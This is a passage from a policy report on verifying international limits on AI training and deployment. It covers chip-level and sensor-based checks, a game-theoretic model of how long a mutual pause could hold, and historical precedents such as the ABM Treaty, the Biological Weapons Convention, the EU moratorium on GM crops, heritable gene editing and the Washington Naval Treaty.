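| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Devices both sides trust, and perhaps new hardware around the chips | Nobody has fully solved how to analyse the data |
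| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Sensors, and a small cluster of trusted chips | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Safe places to report, legal protection and rewards | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Staff's answers to agreed questions | Trained inspectors and access to staff | People may lie successfully |
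| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Little, for states with strong agencies | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Security features in chips would give inspectors the clearest view. The chip would run only approved system software, which would record the chip's work and sign a certificate showing, for example, that a particular model had produced a particular set of answers. A related feature called Confidential Computing could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit.

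But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Engineers can fix some flaws with new software, but not most flaws in the hardware itself. A government may also distrust chips that its rival designed.

The next two layers use separate devices that engineers can design purely for security and add to existing chips. A network tap copies some of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep only random samples or process the data immediately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the problem of how an operator could prove to an auditor that a cluster had run nothing undeclared.

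Inspectors would use readings from physical sensors outside the chips to estimate how much work the chips had done, then check whether the declared work accounted for nearly all of it. They would also rerun random samples of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether the results matched.

Suppose inspectors estimate that a cluster of 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its operator can account for 6.9 million. If the estimate has a margin of error of 5%, or 360,000 chip-hours, inspectors can't tell whether the missing 300,000 are unreported use or measurement error. Such comparisons therefore suit rules about very large training runs better than rules about small ones.

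The last three layers rely on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on its first Gemini models lists 1,254, so a large secret project would probably involve many people who could report it. Whistleblowers need a private way to do this, so Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, where anyone can check their employer's declarations. Interviews could reveal contradictions between colleagues' answers. Baker and colleagues also consider better lie detectors but don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

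Only intelligence agencies can check compliance without the cooperation of the country being checked. Spying is also the most hostile method, and a small country would have to trust what a large one said it had found.

One layer can catch what another misses, partly because they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would detect it. The layers can also protect each other directly. A government that tampered with sensors would need engineers to do it, and any of them could reveal it. Satellite images, financial audits and security cameras could add evidence, but none could complete any of the four checks alone.

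Automation could weaken the layers of verification that rely on people. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer potential whistleblowers. Data centers will still need builders and maintenance staff, but they may know little about what the chips compute.

### How ready the checks are, and what they would cost

According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with fairly little preparation, but the three technical layers are not yet reliable against a determined state. The paper gives no date by which they could be and no total cost, though some of its figures suggest the scale. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023 alone. Precise measurements might need millions of sensors or taps, one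 for every chip. Using one per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

Storing customers' questions and the AI's answers so that inspectors can later check samples would cost perhaps 0.01% as much as producing the answers. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since the records could include medical or classified information. The paper suggests keeping them for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

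In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave rough estimates of the research time for each method.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Research time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Under a year | High |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | What staff know about violations | Under a year | High |
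| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether the chips could take part in a large training run | Under a year | High |
| Power and network readings compared with approved work | Whether chips are still doing what inspectors approved | Under two years | High |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether a declaration is accurate | One to five years | Medium |
| Matching a tested model with a released one | Whether customers have the model that inspectors tested | One to four years | Medium |
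| Secure processors beside AI chips | What a chip is doing, without revealing the details | Two to five years | Medium |

Inspectors could start by counting chips. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones, so tracking new chips from the factory is much easier than looking for secret buildings among tens of thousands of data centers. Millions of chips are already in use, however, and in 2024 nobody had a central record of them. Inspectors could also install cameras at declared sites, as nuclear inspectors do, to confirm that no chips leave.

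Most of the other methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often replace new technology. An inspector who can read the code can find out what a cluster is doing without new hardware. But the code and weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and a government may also regard them as military secrets.

Two years later, the technical work still seems to be at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) used measurements of the electric current to a single Nvidia H200, which is far short of checking a hundred thousand chips in a rival's data center. Limited funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising type of hardware check, and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for a wider range of hardware checks.

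Better hardware checks would not solve the political problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such checks, excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. These may be harder to solve than the technical ones, since neither the United States nor China has shown any willingness to let the other inspect its data centers.

### Why inspectors need to tell training from inference

A limit on training alone has to let inference continue, or customers would lose the models they already use. Both run on the same chips and use the same basic arithmetic. If inspectors could not tell them apart, they would have to either shut down lawful inference or rely on the operator's account of what its chips were doing.

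Training a model and running it differ most clearly in how much the chips communicate. A large training run divides the work among thousands of chips, which must keep sharing corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of corrections takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an answer of 2,000 tokens takes up about 8 kilobytes.

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Each group could still run models that answer questions but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. Images and video need faster connections than text, so the rule could also restrict legal image and video services. Better ways of training over slow connections could eventually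 make the limit ineffective.

Other methods look for patterns in power use or computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these methods can currently distinguish training from inference, but warns that the difference may shrink. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, since the model practises tasks by inference before software adjusts its weights.

A deployment slowdown allows training, and it allows inference for customers who use older models. It forbids running a held-back model for outside customers. Inspectors therefore gain little from knowing that a chip is doing inference, because they need to know which model it is running and for whom.

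Most proposed hardware checks focus on training, so they are less useful for checking limits on deployment. *Beyond Training* (2026) ranks methods for governing inference and finds that some matter much more between countries than within one. These include proof that inference ran in a secure part of a chip, signed records of the tools a model used, and proof that a model went through a capability test. Scher and Thiergart consider the most promising method to be keeping every copy of a model's weights in a few closely watched data centers, so that inspectors would know everywhere the model could run. This works for a model that its developer is holding back, but not for an open-weight model after release.

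If the agreement also limits internal use for research, checking compliance would require examining the content of the work. Knowing which model was used and who used it would not show whether the work served safety or the next training run.

### How long could a pause hold?

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Li Gan is not Joshua Gans, who studied learning from adoption.

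One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer.

Suppose the gap is 30 points, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes the gap at a rate of 10% a month. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 14 months to catch up. Dividing the gap by the follower's initial gain of 4 points a month gives only seven and a half months, because it ignores that diffusion helps less as the gap shrinks. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

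Under the agreement, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume capability work. If inspectors find out in time, the other country resumes too, and both are back in a race. The response window is the time inspectors have to find out. If the follower secretly resumes, the window is the time it needs to catch up, minus any delay before the leader can restart.

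The response window shrinks even if both countries comply with the pause, because they keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's best model has changed.

Cooperation is possible if

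max<sub>i</sub> (ξ<sub>i</sub> / w<sub>i</sub>) ≤ min<sub>i</sub> [(C<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>) / η<sub>i</sub>], where ξ<sub>i</sub> = ln[(T<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>) / (C<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)].

For country i, C is the value of cooperation before paying for monitoring, R is the value of an open race, and T is the value of a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer. The response window is w months. Monitoring costs η per unit of intensity, where one unit means inspectors would discover a secret advance at an average rate of once a month.

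The left side is the monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable for whichever country is harder to deter. It rises when cheating is more tempting (a larger ξ) or the window is shorter. The right side is the most monitoring that both countries would agree to pay for. The monitoring needed to deter a secret advance must therefore cost no more than either country gains from cooperating.

Gan's example sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and η at 27 for both countries. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, units of monitoring. The temptation ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest window at which cooperation still works, about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

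| Version of the example | Shortest workable catch-up time (months) | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, without diffusion | 6.9 | Never |

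Verified safety research extends cooperation because it makes the pause safer. In the example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises C to 2.6. Countries then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay for more monitoring. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks when the example stops applying rather than when cooperation fails. From then on, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

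Deterrence in this model still leaves cheating likely to succeed. At the start, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time to make cheating no better than cooperating on average. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and each country would lose 5.2 as a result, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

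The dates also depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. If the model instead uses the much higher risks from the scenario behind it, where racing has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it leaves out the risk that inspections expose secrets. Even when the condition holds, both countries may still race if each expects the other to.

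### Which results apply if research continues?

Gan's dates measure how quickly a secret programme can overtake a leader that has stopped, so they don't apply to a deployment slowdown that lets both countries continue research. Gan's pause also forbids any adoption that makes AI more capable, including some internal use that a deployment slowdown would allow.

The condition for cooperation still applies, and a release delay easily meets the monitoring part. Customers and journalists would detect a breach with almost no effort. If they took a day on average to notice an early release, the chance of their noticing within a week would be above 99.9%. The other country could also respond quickly, since it would have its own finished models ready to sell.

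The gain from cooperating would be smaller, however. In Gan's example, 0.6 of the 1.5 gain comes from saved development costs and 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe. A release delay saves no research costs and leaves the risks of internal use in place. Countries could still gain time for security work and adjustment, but they might decide this isn't worth the lost sales. If the model released early is open-weight, no response can fully undo the breach.

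If the release delay grew each year, unreleased progress would build up and the reward for releasing early would rise, so the penalties would probably have to rise too.

Limits on internal use have most of the same problems as Gan's pause. Violations are hidden, monitoring is expensive, and a country that used its best models for research could gain an advantage before anyone noticed. The result is especially discouraging when a follower has as much compute as the leader, because it could catch up in 4.4 months even without diffusion, which is too little time for the monitoring in the main example.

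Matched safety work could strengthen any of these agreements by making cooperation more valuable to both sides. During a release delay, for example, both countries could commit to using their unreleased models to find flaws in widely used software. Inspectors could check much of that work against the fixes that software makers publish.

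## Has the world ever limited a technology's use while allowing research?

Governments have several times restricted the use of a technology while leaving research on it legal, with mixed results. A limit on missile defences lasted 30 years, while the Soviet Union broke a ban on biological weapons from the start.

| Case | What the rule bars or barred | What stayed legal | Who checked | Where the line blurred |
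|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences, 1972–2002 | Nationwide defences; developing or testing mobile and space-based ones | Research; tests of fixed systems at agreed sites; one small defence per country | Each side's satellites, and a joint commission | When research became development, and whether the rules covered lasers |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Developing, making or keeping them | Defensive and medical work | No inspectors | Whether work on a germ was defensive |
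| Genetically modified crops in the EU, about 1998–2004 | New approvals, unofficially | Research, field trials and crops already approved | EU and national regulators | When caution became a refusal to decide |
| Heritable human genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, in most countries with a policy | Laboratory work on embryos in some countries | National regulators, ethics committees and clinics | Whether laboratory work was preparation for a birth |
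| Solar geoengineering, since 2010 | Activities that may affect biodiversity, without legal force | Small studies in a controlled setting | National authorities, if anyone | When an outdoor experiment becomes use |

### Missile defences

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. Each feared that the other might feel safe enough behind such a defence to strike first, and each had a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to defending two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they agreed on one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States dismantled its own because it cost more than the limited protection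 was worth.

The ABM Treaty did not limit research. The United States and the Soviet Union could develop and test fixed, land-based systems, but only at agreed ranges, such as White Sands in New Mexico and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. They could not develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a study from about 1990 that defends the treaty, explains that limits on research would have been very difficult to verify. Mobile systems were a bigger worry because, once a country had tested them, it could quickly deploy them across its territory.

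These rules gave each side years of warning, because a nationwide defence needed huge radars that were slow to build, and spy satellites could see the construction. The treaty barred both countries from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding work from them. In 1983 the United States announced that it had found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The check worked, but the Soviet Union took until 1989 to admit the violation and offer to dismantle the radar.

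The line between research and development was vaguer. American negotiators thought development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this, but nobody asked for a formal definition. The distinction mattered much more after March 1983, when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences that might include lasers and particle beams in space.

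In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed testing and development of defences based on new physical concepts, and banned only their deployment. The dispute was over the treaty's definition of an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, this list only gave the examples of 1972, so the ban on tests in space also covered lasers. On the new "broad" reading, the list was complete, and lasers came only under an extra statement, printed in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which required the two countries to agree on limits for any defences based on "other physical principles".

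The broad reading had some merit. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, sent McFarlane a memo, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, the day after the broadcast. He wrote that the Soviet Union had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems and only reluctantly agreed to limit their deployment. He still advised keeping SDI within its existing plans. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* made the practical argument that the United States could not judge new defences with confidence without fully investigating the new technologies, including by testing.

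The evidence for the traditional reading is stronger. An American negotiator proposed the words "currently consisting of" after reminding his Soviet counterparts that there could be future systems, and the Soviets described accepting the words as a significant concession. All the senior American negotiators except Nitze rejected the broad reading. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, found the wording ambiguous but thought an unbiased reader would probably favour the traditional view, because a permanent treaty could not end an arms race if it covered only old technology.

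The Reagan administration called the broad reading legally correct but said it would keep to the traditional one for the time being. The 1986 summit at Reykjavik collapsed because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted all SDI work confined to the laboratory and Reagan insisted on freedom to test. In 1987 Congress used its control of the budget to block tests that were illegal under the traditional reading. Research continued legally, and by 1990 SDI had cost about $20 billion.

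Supporters of SDI worried that research could not survive for long without testing. A paper in the CIA's online archive, also called *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, predicted that the traditional reading would make SDI an endless, wasteful research programme and eventually stop it.

President George W. Bush wanted a national defence against small missile attacks, but the treaty's limits on testing and deployment prevented it. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, he gave formal notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, and the United States left six months later, as the treaty allowed. The country has since deployed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on interceptors in space, which the treaty would have banned the country from even testing. The treaty probably helped keep research and use separate for three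 decades, as did the technology's cost and poor performance.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but lets them keep germs and toxins for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines. Britain's original draft also banned research and included a right to inspect sites. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

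At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, the company's staff was split roughly evenly between developing weapons and working on cures.

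Weapons work was very hard to tell apart from research, because a scientist who grows anthrax to test a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one who grows it for a bomb. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that any country with a significant drug industry has facilities and expertise that it could use to make weapons. The Soviet government also built at least seven standby factories that could together begin making thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. It could therefore prepare for large-scale production without keeping an equally large stockpile that others might find.

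In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States had no right to send inspectors. Western governments learned much more in October 1989, when the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed their Soviet counterparts as many as fifteen times to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it existed.

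His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. Russia also agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits failed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, so nobody outside Russia could tell whether the work had stopped.

Without inspections, a government that keeps its promises also has trouble proving it. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but for more than a year afterwards American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not cause the Soviet Union to expand its own programme. But a government in a similar position might well believe such a report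 and start cheating because it thinks its rival already has.

Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said inspections would expose commercial and defense secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies and governments could raise much the same objections to data center inspections.

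The convention has still done some good. Governments now treat biological weapons as illegitimate, and none openly claims to have them. Even a ban on research would probably not have stopped a Soviet government that was willing to break the ban on production. But legal research gave its weapons programme a plausible cover, and there were no inspectors to check it.

### Europe's genetically modified crops

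Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by changing its DNA, for example to make it resist insects. In the late 1990s, companies needed EU approval to sell GM crops in Europe. The EU stopped granting new approvals in October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block any more until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium and later denied that one had existed. InforMEA, a United Nations site on environmental treaties, attributes the blockage to the five governments, the European Commission, or both.

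The moratorium covered only new approvals. Scientists could still work on GM plants, companies could apply for field trials, and farmers could grow crops the EU had approved earlier. Research still declined. Firms had less reason to develop seeds they might never be allowed to sell. A 2003 study for the European Commission reported that notifications of field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998, and many companies said they had cancelled projects.

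Europe's moratorium slowed the adoption of GM crops there but did not stop them from spreading elsewhere. Farmers worldwide planted 60 times as much land with GM crops in 2006 as in 1996, according to *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007). The United States had more than half of the total, followed by Argentina, Brazil and Canada.

The EU's moratorium on approving biotech products also led to a trade dispute. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles disputes between its members. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires members to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had broken this rule with a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. According to the US Trade Representative's *Measures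 Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the case.

The panel gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. Regulators could take whatever time they reasonably needed to determine with adequate confidence whether a product met their requirements. The complaining countries failed to show undue delay even for a GM potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years.

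The panel did not accept the two main reasons for the moratorium. The first was that the existing law was inadequate and the EU was preparing a better one. The panel answered that a future law's requirements did not yet apply, and that the EU could have approved products in the meantime with similar conditions attached. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel allowed caution within reasonable limits, but said that incomplete science did not prevent a government from reaching a decision. Otherwise, any country could avoid the rule on delay by saying it wanted to know more.

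The ruling was narrower than its critics feared, because the panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal. The Oakland Institute, a campaign group, stressed in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that countries could still have strict safety laws and reject a product. However, they would need evidence. The panel also ruled against several EU countries that had banned EU-approved products, because they had not based the bans on proper risk assessments.

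### What the ruling means for delaying AI

The agreement in the GM case would not apply to most AI systems. A medical device or robot that contains AI would more likely come under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which requires governments to finish checking a product as quickly as possible. An online chatbot is probably a service. Under the WTO's agreement on services, a government that requires permission to supply a service must answer applicants within a reasonable time, at least in sectors it has agreed to open to foreign firms. Later panels do not have to follow the GM ruling, but they could easily reason the same way.

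A government that held back all new AI models until it had written its rules would have a weak defence, because the EU made a very similar argument about labelling in the GM case and it failed. Exporting countries could have cited that case if European regulators had kept high-risk AI systems off the market until the AI Act's overdue standards were ready.

A delay would be easier to defend if a law already required it, if it applied equally to domestic and foreign models, and if officials used the time for specific tests. A six-month delay to look for dangerous hacking abilities and repair the software at risk has a clear purpose, but a delay meant only to give society time to adjust is harder to justify as a check on a product. Governments could also rely on WTO exceptions for public order, health and national security, though a panel might ask for evidence that the delay was necessary.

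An international agreement to slow deployment would not automatically protect its members from a complaint by a country outside it. In the GM case, the EU relied on a treaty about the safe handling of modified organisms. According to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel decided it did not have to consider the treaty because none of the three complaining countries was a party. The EU could therefore agree with China to delay releases, for example, and still face a complaint from the United States.

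Lawyers have begun to examine whether AI rules conflict with trade law. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, considers whether even the AI Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, might violate WTO law. Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, recommends using the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, where members can discuss each other's draft AI rules before a formal dispute arises.

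The practical risk is modest, because WTO cases are slow. In the GM case, almost ten months passed between the complaint and the appointment of the panel's members, so a single six-month delay would have ended before they started work. The EU resumed approving GM products in 2004. The United States did not ask permission to retaliate until January 2008, almost five years after it complained, and the two sides suspended that request within weeks. A rule that delayed every new AI model would last long enough for a panel to judge it, but a government under pressure from Washington would probably worry more about immediate tariffs than a ruling years later.

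### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that the resulting child could pass on. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues in *The CRISPR Journal* found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Far fewer had a specific policy on editing embryos in the laboratory, which 11 allowed and 23 prohibited.

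Britain lets licensed researchers edit human embryos but makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a woman. Its fertility regulator issued the first license for this research in 2016, and researchers may not keep an embryo growing for more than 14 days. In the United States, the federal government does not fund research that destroys embryos, but private laboratories in most states may do such research. Since the end of 2015, Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a clinical trial with edited embryos.

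In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. A third edited child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already banned implanting such embryos, but they carried no serious penalties. His team had forged documents from an ethics review, and several American scientists who knew of his plans did not publicly raise the alarm.

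Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, because the editing was unreliable and the girls did not need it to avoid HIV. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal law so that anyone who implants an edited embryo can go to prison for up to seven years.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for countries to adopt a moratorium on clinical use of heritable editing, perhaps for five years. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of the editing method that He Jiankui had used. The proposal explicitly exempted laboratory research and treatments whose changes would not pass to patients' children. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended measures including a way to report unsafe or illegal work. No worldwide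 treaty followed, though a European convention forbids heritable editing in about 30 countries.

The limit on using gene-edited embryos to start pregnancies has mostly held, since no further births of gene-edited children had come to light by the end of 2025. It depends on an unmistakable step, a doctor's transfer of the embryo from a dish to a woman's body. An embryo cannot become a child without that transfer, and a laboratory scientist ordinarily has no reason to arrange one. But the checks failed in 2018 because they depended on honest paperwork, and the failure became public only after the twins were born.

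Commercial interest in heritable editing has since grown. In May 2025 three international organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on its clinical use. A few months later an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe. The company says it will not go further unless research shows that it is safe, but its investors probably hope that the technology will eventually be used.

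### Solar geoengineering and the case against research

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most discussed version, aircraft would copy the effect of large volcanic eruptions by spreading tiny particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. This would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes warming, and it could change rainfall in ways that harm some countries.

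In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until it had an adequate scientific basis and its risks had been properly assessed. They made an exception for small studies in a "controlled setting", provided the studies were needed to gather specific data and were assessed beforehand. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. Members reaffirmed the decision in 2024 but have not said how small a study must be, or whether a controlled setting can be outdoors.

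Disputes over outdoor experiments have filled this gap. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. They called it off after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets, without asking anyone, released balloons in Mexico that carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and it began selling "cooling credits". Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

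Research funding has increased anyway. In 2025 a British government agency awarded about £57 million for projects that include a few small outdoor experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million the same year and said it hoped to start testing its particles aboard a high-flying aircraft in 2026. Tennessee and Florida have banned releases meant to change the weather or sunlight, which rules out most outdoor research as well as use.

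Many opponents of solar geoengineering think that allowing research makes use more likely. In 2022 Frank Biermann and other scholars proposed an international "non-use agreement", under which governments would refuse to fund the technology's development and would ban outdoor experiments, patents and use. The scholars do not believe that existing institutions could control the technology fairly, and they fear that even the prospect of using it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

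Research could lead to use. It makes the technology cheaper and quicker to deploy in a crisis, and it gives scientists, companies and investors a stake in its use. Small experiments also create demand for larger ones. In a 2010 article in *Science*, Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could learn how particles would affect the climate without releasing them on a large scale for years, which would itself be deployment.

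Supporters of research reply that not studying the technology is also dangerous. A government facing a deadly heatwave might use it even if no one had studied it, and research might reveal a good reason never to do so. In *Science* in 2013, Edward Parson and David Keith proposed a moratorium on projects above a certain size while allowing very small experiments below a much lower limit. Researchers would then know more clearly which experiments were allowed than they do under the 2010 decision, but the proposal would not answer the objection that small experiments create pressure for larger ones.

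The history of missile defence gives some support to both sides. SDI created an organised group that wanted to test and deploy what it had studied. But a Soviet adviser reported in 1988 that his country had examined laser weapons and space-based interceptors years earlier and rejected them as impractical. Research can therefore end a project, especially when it shows the technology does not work.

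The argument that research leads to deployment is stronger for AI than for geoengineering, because AI already works well enough for companies to sell it, while geoengineering has almost no paying customers. Delay may still be possible, since some research isn't used until many years later. But an agreement that leaves AI research unrestricted would probably face constant pressure to shorten the delay.

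### Which features kept the line clear, and does AI have them?

The clearest limits separated research from use at a step that research did not require and outsiders could eventually see, such as building a giant radar or starting a pregnancy. The general release of an AI model is even easier to see. A developer's internal use of a model is more like the work at Biopreparat, where the same people and equipment could be used for permitted or banned work.

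The ABM Treaty also worked because a country needed years to turn permitted research into a nationwide defence, which gave the other side warning. People can use a finished AI model without a construction programme, so an AI agreement would have to create warning time, for example by requiring developers to register a model with inspectors months before release.

Each superpower could check the other's radars without its permission. Countries could check AI releases the same way, but not research or internal use. The Soviet weapons programme and He Jiankui's forged documents are reasons not to rely on declarations alone.

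Precise definitions mattered, though less than visible acts. The words "currently consisting of" caused years of conflict after new technology arrived. AI changes much faster than missile defence did, so a definition based on today's chatbots would soon be out of date. Defining release by its effect, as giving outsiders the benefit of a new model's work, would also cover later products.

The biggest difference between AI and the successful cases is how much people gain by breaking the limits. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and very few scientists wanted to create gene-edited babies. GM crops are a closer comparison, because companies had finished products and farmers elsewhere were already buying them. Europe delayed new approvals for about five years, but it lost some of its own research and a trade case while its competitors carried on. The commercial pressure to end a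 worldwide delay in releasing AI would be far greater than it was for GM crops.

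## When have agreed limits between rivals held?

Rivals have kept agreed limits for decades when each main party gained more from the limit than from a race and could detect a serious breach in time to respond. When limits ended, it was usually because one party no longer benefited, often as a country outside the agreement was catching up. Six well-known cases cover warships, nuclear weapons, industrial chemicals and genetic research.

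### Warships, 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began an expensive race to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to give up 30 ships, finished or planned, if Britain gave up 23 and Japan 25. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), he offered to give up 846,000 tons of ships, and the United States finally gave up 771,000.

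The Washington Naval Treaty limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five powers could not start building any for ten years (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

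The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other when they began a large ship and how big it would be, and learned the rest from naval attachés, spies and newspapers. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so other navies could discover an illegal one early and start building their own, which was the only penalty the treaty set.

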